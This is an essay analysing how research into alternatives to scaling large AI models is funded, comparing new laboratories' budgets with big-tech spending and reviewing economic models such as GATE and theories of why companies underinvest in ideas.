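In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give academics the compute that companies have. A government task force recommended $2.6 billion for it over six years in January 2023. A pilot that the National Science Foundation started a year later has given hundreds of projects access to computers, data and models from federal agencies and companies. Researchers can use these for unusual ideas, but the programme does not favour them. Even with the recommended funding, NAIRR's yearly budget would equal what the big four spend in about five hours.

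In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion from public and private sources for a few "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, to train very large models. Europe's biggest scheme is therefore an investment in scaling. RAISE, a pilot programme for AI in science, began later that year with €107 million.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) comes closest to funding alternatives as such. It set aside £42 million for a programme that aims to make AI hardware more than a thousand times cheaper by finding different kinds of chips and training methods. The big four spend that much on capital projects in about 40 minutes. Governments have also become shareholders. The UK's Sovereign AI fund invested in Ineffable, according to FutureSearch. Sacra's *AMI Labs*, a company profile, lists France's public investment bank and Singapore's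 state-owned Temasek among AMI's backers.

### Half a day of capital spending

The big four plan about $2 billion a day of capital spending in 2026, so a billion-dollar round for a new laboratory equals half a day of their spending. The eleven laboratories in the table have raised a week's worth in total. These comparisons are of little use because capital spending mostly serves customers.

Research spending is a fairer basis for comparison. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If two thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about $6.6 billion on them that quarter, about as much as the ten laboratories other than SSI have together raised since they began.

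Those laboratories will spread their money over several years. If they and SSI spend their combined $15 billion over three years, that is $5 billion a year. Anthropic is spending roughly $26 billion a year on research compute, and OpenAI would spend about $25 billion in 2026 if half of its $50 billion compute budget goes to research. The laboratories pursuing other approaches would then have about a tenth as much as those two companies spend on research compute, or about 4 per cent as much without SSI.

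But most of the $51 billion pays for tuning, training and agents that write code. If only a tenth of it goes to exploring new ideas, that is $5 billion, as much as the alternative laboratories can spend in total. If the share is a quarter, as it was for Kyutai's Moshi, it is $13 billion. The alternatives are a small part of AI research but possibly a large part of the search for something different. This comparison somewhat overstates their share, because they also have to pay for salaries and tuning.

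Companies pursuing approaches other than scaling are well funded by past standards. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) alone has more than that.

### What researchers say about scaling

Sutskever was among the earliest believers in scaling, so his change of emphasis attracted much attention. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research. According to ifeng's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he expected more data and compute to keep improving models but not to repeat the leaps of the previous decade. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. A model may be trained on thousands of programming problems and still make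 mistakes that a student with a hundred hours of practice would not.

He also said in the interview that there were by then more companies than ideas. This comes close to saying that the field has already covered the ideas it can see, and that another laboratory with the same ideas would add little. He noted that AlexNet and the Transformer had taken little compute to find, so a company could do important research without the largest computer. Eight months later, SSI took $5 billion from Nvidia. The company, which is the best-funded alternative to scaling, now plans to scale. It explained, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This is consistent with what he had said, since an idea may take little compute to find and still take a lot to prove.

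LeCun goes further and says that nobody will reach human-level AI with language models. Two of his arguments use arithmetic that is easy to check.

The first concerns errors. If each token has a small chance e of putting the answer on a wrong track, and the model can't get back, then:

chance that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula is correct, but its assumption that the model can't recover from a mistake is doubtful, because models that reason at length often notice a mistake and go back. If a program checks the work after every 100 tokens and the model repeats any failed step, each attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A step then takes 1.1 attempts on average, and the model can finish an answer of any length.

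LeCun also argues that a small child has seen more data than Meta's small Llama 3 model was trained on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, which adds up to 115 terabytes. The model's 15 trillion training tokens come to about 60 terabytes, at 4 bytes per token. However, much of what the eyes send is repetitive, while people have already condensed what they know into text. Blind children also learn to reason, which suggests that the number of bytes is a poor measure of what one can learn from them.

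Many researchers share some of this scepticism. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The respondents chose to take part, and academics may undervalue a method they can't afford. The question was also about the final goal, and someone can doubt that scaling will lead to general intelligence while still expecting another five years of large gains from it.

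Scaled models have improved a lot since then. GPT-6 Astra came out just over a year after GPT-5 and gained 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel that the age of general intelligence had begun, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Zvi writes in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, before Anthropic cut it to 76,000. Mathematicians have had only weeks to study it. If it holds up, the proof is very hard to reconcile with the claim that errors must pile up in long answers, although here a checker outside the model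 caught them.

These results don't isolate the effect of scaling, because developers also changed how they train. Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and cooperating agents all contributed, and nobody has published how much each added. The results also come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a machine can check an answer, so they are little evidence against LeCun's doubts, which concern the physical world. The complaint about continual learning also still applies to models on the market. The least accurate prediction was the broad one that language models were about to stop improving.

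### Do they lack money, compute, people or time?

In November 2025 Axios doubted that star founders could keep up with far richer rivals such as Anthropic (*Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, 2025). Since then AMI, Ineffable, Flapping Airplanes and Discovery Loop have each raised a billion dollars, three of them in their first round, and Discovery Loop had more offers than it could accept. Money matters less for testing ideas than for competing on size. Amazon has committed $50 billion to OpenAI (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026), more than Radical Ventures' 40 laboratories have raised in total.

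Radical Ventures thinks the real constraint is guaranteed access to compute over several years. Whether this limits a laboratory depends on what it wants to do. If Ineffable spent half of its $1.1 billion on chips at $2 an hour, it would get 275 million H100-hours. That is enough to develop Olmo 3 more than thirty times over, and enough for thousands of small experiments, but only enough for one and a half final runs the size of GPT-4.5's. A laboratory in this position can find a new method and show that it works in medium-sized models, but it can't show that the method beats the world's best models, which is what customers and sceptics will ask about.

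This gap won't close soon. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, Ineffable 0.16 and AMI 0.03. Their combined capacity would be a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The forecast ranges are very wide, from 0.06 to 1.09 gigawatts for SSI. Renting capacity is possible but expensive. Reflection pays $150 million a month for part of a SpaceX data centre. At that rate, all the money it has raised would last two and a half years.

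These labs have few employees for the money they have raised. SSI has just over 50 and has raised about $160 million for each of them, six times as much per employee as Anthropic. AMI had about a dozen when it raised its $1 billion, according to TechBriefly (2026). The small size is partly deliberate. SSI's co-founder Daniel Levy wrote that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer" ("cracked" is slang for extremely good). There is no shortage of applicants. Thousands applied to Discovery Loop within a day of its launch, and Dean says the founders held more than 400 interviews to build a team of 43.

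Experienced researchers are in short supply. FutureSearch notes that their employers can make them wait 6 to 12 months before joining a rival, and pay them heavily to stay. Thinking Machines lost several of its founders to OpenAI and Meta within a year of its launch. Where the new companies' founders used to work may matter even more for finding new ideas. More than 40 of them worked at DeepMind, more than at the other three leading laboratories combined, so they may share the same blind spots. But DeepMind also had the strongest tradition of learning without human data among the big laboratories, and Silver's approach plainly comes from there.

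The laboratories pursuing other approaches most clearly lack time. AMI raised its money in March 2026 and Ineffable in April, so their lack of results in December is not evidence against them. SSI has had two and a half years, but it keeps its work secret. Among the laboratories that had money before 2025, Liquid AI and Sakana have published useful work, but no frontier developer is known to have rebuilt its main models around it. The cheap looping networks came from Sapient and from one researcher at Samsung, without a billion-dollar funding round. If well-funded alternatives still have no major results by about 2029, that would begin to suggest that the neglected ideas were poor.

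FutureSearch expects a frontier model from SSI in 2031, from Ineffable in 2036 and from AMI in 2039, and believes that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before then. It concludes that investors in these labs must be betting that language models will level off. Anthropic warned in its share-listing documents that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, according to Zvi's *AI #193*. FutureSearch admits that its forecasts for AMI are flawed because they depend on rankings that mostly test text, and AMI doesn't plan to compete on those.

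Investors also don't need to believe that language models will level off. Suppose someone bought shares in Ineffable at a valuation of $5.1 billion and thinks that, if it succeeds, it will be worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing. That investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is about one in 300. If later funding rounds dilute the stake to a tenth of its original size, the chance has to be about one in 30. An investor who thinks the current leaders are very likely to win could still consider that a reasonable bet.

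Faster AI research could help the small laboratories as much as it hurts them. If agents can write and run an experiment for a few dollars, a team of 20 can test ideas that once needed 200 engineers. But the leading developers get the best agents first and can run many more of them. They could also copy a rival's method within months of its publication, and they would already have the chips to use it to train full-size models.

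## Economic models of how much to invest, and in what

Economists have tried to work out how much the world should spend on AI, and whether competing companies would spend it on the right things. A field can receive too little money, or enough money in the wrong places, and the evidence for these two problems is quite different.

### A planner for the world economy

The most detailed attempt to calculate how much to invest in AI is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who runs the world economy for the benefit of households. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as factories), computing hardware, and research into better chips and algorithms. An earlier model, which Tom Davidson built for the foundation Open Philanthropy,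 takes the pace of investment as given, whereas GATE calculates the pace that would serve households best over many decades.

The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Money buys chips, and research makes chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*.
2. As more effective compute goes into training, AI can do more of the tasks that people now do for pay. Each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do all of them.
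3. The remaining compute runs AI workers, who raise output, so the planner has more to invest the next year.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the GATE model's default simulation put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or about 24 per cent of world output. That is about sixty times the big four's capital spending that year. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a summary that accompanied the paper, gave a similar figure of 20 per cent and called it unrealistic. The model's documentation, also by Epoch AI, recommends using GATE to study broad patterns and warns that its numbers are unreliable.

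### Which assumptions produce $25 trillion

The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho explain most of the result by the value of automating that work sooner. A rough formula shows what else matters:

most worth spending = chance of success × share of the gain that investors keep × years saved × $50 trillion

GATE assumes that AI will certainly do every task eventually, and it counts the whole gain to households. Reaching that point a year sooner is then worth $50 trillion, so spending $25 trillion to do so is worthwhile. But nobody knows the chance of success or the share of the gain that investors would keep. If both are 10 per cent, the value of saving a year falls a hundredfold to $500 billion, which is less than the big four plan to spend in 2026.

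Potlogea and Ho tried to make the planner behave more like real investors. They first added an *R&D wedge*, which represents ideas that spill over to other companies. With the wedge set to 10, the planner counts only a tenth of the money spent on research when estimating what the research will achieve. The planner's investment in 2025 barely changed. They then added a 50 per cent chance that AI can never do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and investment fell to about 15 per cent of world output, still about forty times what the big four spent.

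The wedge probably has so little effect because it applies only to research, while much of the planner's money goes into chip factories and data centres. The formula for algorithmic progress, a version of the Jones equation, also weakens it:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = θ × (research spending)^0.14 ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^0.32

Because the exponent is small (0.14), counting only a tenth of the spending lowers expected growth by just 28 per cent. If the simulation follows this formula, a wedge of 10 represents a fairly mild spillover.

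By the same formula, doubling the research budget speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 10 per cent. Epoch AI multiplied the λ of 0.4 for Stockfish by 0.35 to get 0.14, because it assumed that extra money turns only partly into extra research work. The return to research spending is then 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.44, which is near the bottom of the range of estimates for AI. Epoch AI put the world's initial spending on algorithm research at $5 billion a year, based on 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. That figure leaves out experiments, although OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, objected that the model does not treat experimental compute separately. He thought experiments took more computing than either training or useful inference.

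GATE also requires a limit on how efficient algorithms can become. The paper gives a range from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level and calls the number highly speculative. Because this limit is a guess about how much improvement remains, GATE can't show whether the easy gains are running out.

GATE's default forecast for 2027 is 23 per cent growth in the world economy, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. In empiricrafting's podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. They found little justification for the curve relating compute to automated tasks. They also objected that every pair of tasks in GATE is equally easy to substitute, so trimming a hedge can replace driving a bus as readily as it can replace mowing a lawn. Software in GATE can also replace people at physical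 work without a robot. Some omissions lower the forecast instead, since the model leaves out faster progress in every other technology.

Another planner model, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy. It gives a different path over time, in which the best share of output to invest in AI first falls and later rises. The share falls because AI's help with research becomes less valuable as ideas get harder to find, and rises because the full benefits of automation take decades to arrive. The model covers ideas across the whole economy, not only ideas about AI, but it still shows that scarcer ideas need not mean total investment in AI should keep falling.

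### Cash, debt and revenue in 2026

Actual spending is far below GATE's figure, but it is already close to the cash that the largest companies generate from their operations. In the first nine months of 2026, the big four paid $497 billion for property and equipment, not counting finance leases, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Their operations brought in $498 billion in cash, up 24 per cent, so they had just over $1 billion left, compared with $144 billion a year earlier.

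*Free cash flow* is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. Alphabet's was about minus $5 billion over the nine months, and Ynet reports that the company burned about $9 billion in the third quarter alone. Amazon's must also have been negative, by at least $8 billion, because the companies' combined operating cash barely covered their capital spending, and Meta and Microsoft had cash left over. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in those nine months, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

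The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. According to LaC News24, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $125 billion. If capital spending in 2027 is as high as Bank of America thinks possible, the largest cloud companies will have a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

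Capital spending can't keep growing three or four times as fast as cash without ever more outside money, which gives lenders and shareholders influence over the spending. Alphabet's fall in October suggests that shareholders are already uneasy. This doesn't prove that the companies are spending too much, because it makes sense to borrow for a project that will pay well.

Revenue is the best evidence that the spending will pay off. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The total rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI only its own share, which inflates Anthropic's figure by comparison. Growth may have slowed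 during 2026. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again.

The big four's capital spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.15 trillion. If everything they bought lasted six years, as Google's servers do, it would have to earn about $190 billion a year just to recover its price, before electricity and wages. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry had annualized revenue of about $175 billion in June. That is too little to justify the spending today, but revenue would be more than enough if it tripled again. The $190 billion also overstates how much AI must earn, because buildings last much longer than six years and some of the equipment serves search and advertising.

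Customers are buying the computing power. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 per cent, Ynet reports, though some of that money comes from the AI laboratories. In May, Epoch AI reported that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent during the year. If companies had built too much, one would expect the price to fall.

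Revenue is weaker evidence about research. You and Bye point out that it grows when models improve but also when more people start using existing models, so it would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped. They had thought growth would naturally slow as the laboratories ran out of easy technical gains. Instead it accelerated, which they link to coding agents becoming good enough in late 2025. The acceleration could reflect one large gain still spreading through the economy, or it could be a sign of more gains to come.

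If revenue disappoints, companies may sharply cut their spending on scaling, and progress would then depend more on algorithms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. Laboratories that can't afford the next generation would have a strong reason to look for cheaper ways to improve their models, but less money to test them.

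### Ideas are harder to sell than computing time

A company that owns a data centre can charge for every hour of its use, but rivals can use a better training method for free once it appears in a paper or a researcher who knows it changes employer. Patents offer little protection, because outsiders can't easily see how a closed model was trained. Google's patent on the Transformer did not stop competitors from using the design.

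Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that companies would spend too little on invention. Later economists asked how competition affects which inventions companies pursue. In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani showed that researchers crowd into the most valuable problems, even if nobody copies anything. Suppose ten laboratories are racing for an improvement worth $100 million to the winner, and each has the same chance. An eleventh laboratory can expect $100 million ÷ 11, or about $9 million, by joining them. It could instead work alone on a neglected improvement worth $8 million, which it would certainly find. It joins the race, which somebody would have won anyway, and nobody finds the neglected improvement. The extra competitor may bring the discovery forward, but it ignores most of the expected winnings that the other ten lose.

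In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), Daron Acemoglu argues that markets explore too few alternative technologies. If a technology will become useful only after several years, others will probably have improved on it by then and will earn the profits, so companies prefer methods that are profitable now. A new design for language models that needs five years of tuning to beat the Transformer would face this problem.

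Both are general models of research, and neither contains figures for AI. They predict the direction of the mistake but not its size.

### A company that sensibly buys chips

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year selling the output of its AI models, and customers want more than it can supply, as Anthropic says its customers do. The company has $500 million to spend and two ways to spend it.

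More chips would let it serve 10 per cent more customers. That is certain, and brings in $1 billion over the year, or $500 million after the cost. The alternative is to test a new algorithm that has a one in four chance of letting the company serve 60 per cent more customers with the chips it has. The expected gain is 15 per cent, or $1.5 billion over the year, so the idea is the better investment if the company can keep it to itself. Once rivals copy it, they can all serve 60 per cent more, prices fall, and the benefit passes to customers. If that removes the company's whole gain:

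expected revenue from the idea = ¼ × 60% × $10 billion × (months before rivals copy it ÷ 12)

| Rivals copy the idea after | Expected revenue ($ million) | Less the cost ($ million) | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 375 | −125 | chips |
| 6 months | 750 | 250 | chips |
| 8 months | 1,000 | 500 | equal |
| 12 months | 1,500 | 1,000 | idea |

The company should buy chips unless it can keep the idea secret for more than eight months. If there are five such companies and the idea spreads to all of them at once, the expected gain in output is 15 per cent of $50 billion, or $7.5 billion at the old prices. The extra output would be worth less than that, because customers buy the most useful things first, but even half that amount is almost four times what the chips bring in. The companies therefore invest too little in research from the point of view of the industry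 and its customers, although each has made the right choice for its shareholders.

If all five companies bought 10 per cent more chips, prices would fall a little too, and the certain gain would be smaller than in the example.

Estimates of how much of an idea's value companies keep vary widely. William Nordhaus calculated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value they had created since 1948. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found in 2013 that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it, which would allow companies a much larger share. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

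### Secrecy, pay and size

**Laboratories now publish less.** When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training method. In the example, a company that could extend its lead from three months to twelve would choose the idea. But secrecy doesn't always protect a lead for that long. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a published method. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, but a lead ends just as soon if rivals find the method themselves.

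**High pay for researchers is a poor measure of how much a company gains by funding new ideas.** Epoch AI notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous packages and delivered soup to some of them himself. Companies plainly value people who have ideas, but Meta was also buying experience of running large training projects and knowledge that its new staff had gained at other companies' expense. If a researcher can take a discovery to a rival who would pay $50 million for it, the first employer has to match the offer or lose exclusive use of the discovery. Either way, it keeps less of what its research budget produced.

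**The biggest companies benefit from their own ideas even when rivals copy them, because they use those ideas on a large scale.** By Epoch AI's estimate, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If its researchers find a way to save 1 per cent of all AI computing, Google gets about a quarter of the total saving even if everyone copies the method immediately, as long as competition doesn't force it to pass the saving on to customers. Google published the Transformer for others to use, but by 2019 it was using BERT, a model based on it, to interpret search queries. This large-scale use is probably the best reason to expect a modest gap between what ideas are worth to the industry and what companies will pay for them. The argument applies best to savings on work a company does for itself, and hardly at all to a small laboratory that rents its chips.

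Competition can also lead companies to overinvest in research in the short run if they expect the winner to take most of the market, according to Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI. He adds that companies ignore their research's possible harms as well as its benefits to others, so it isn't obvious that society would want more research.

The laboratories have large budgets for experiments, which rules out the simple version of the argument, that companies don't pay for ideas because they can't own them. A narrower version predicts that companies will prefer improvements that rivals can't easily use, because they need a giant cluster, private data or hundreds of engineers, and will neglect simple methods that anyone can copy. Muon fits this prediction. Keller Jordan, its main developer, published it openly with his collaborators and later joined OpenAI, so his reward came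 through his reputation. Acemoglu expected researchers like Jordan, who follow their own interests, to partly make up for the research that companies neglect.

Chain-of-thought prompting and the Chinchilla rule fit less well. Both are simple and easy to copy, and both came from Google's laboratories. But Google published them in early 2022, before ChatGPT gave the company a strong commercial reason to keep such work secret.
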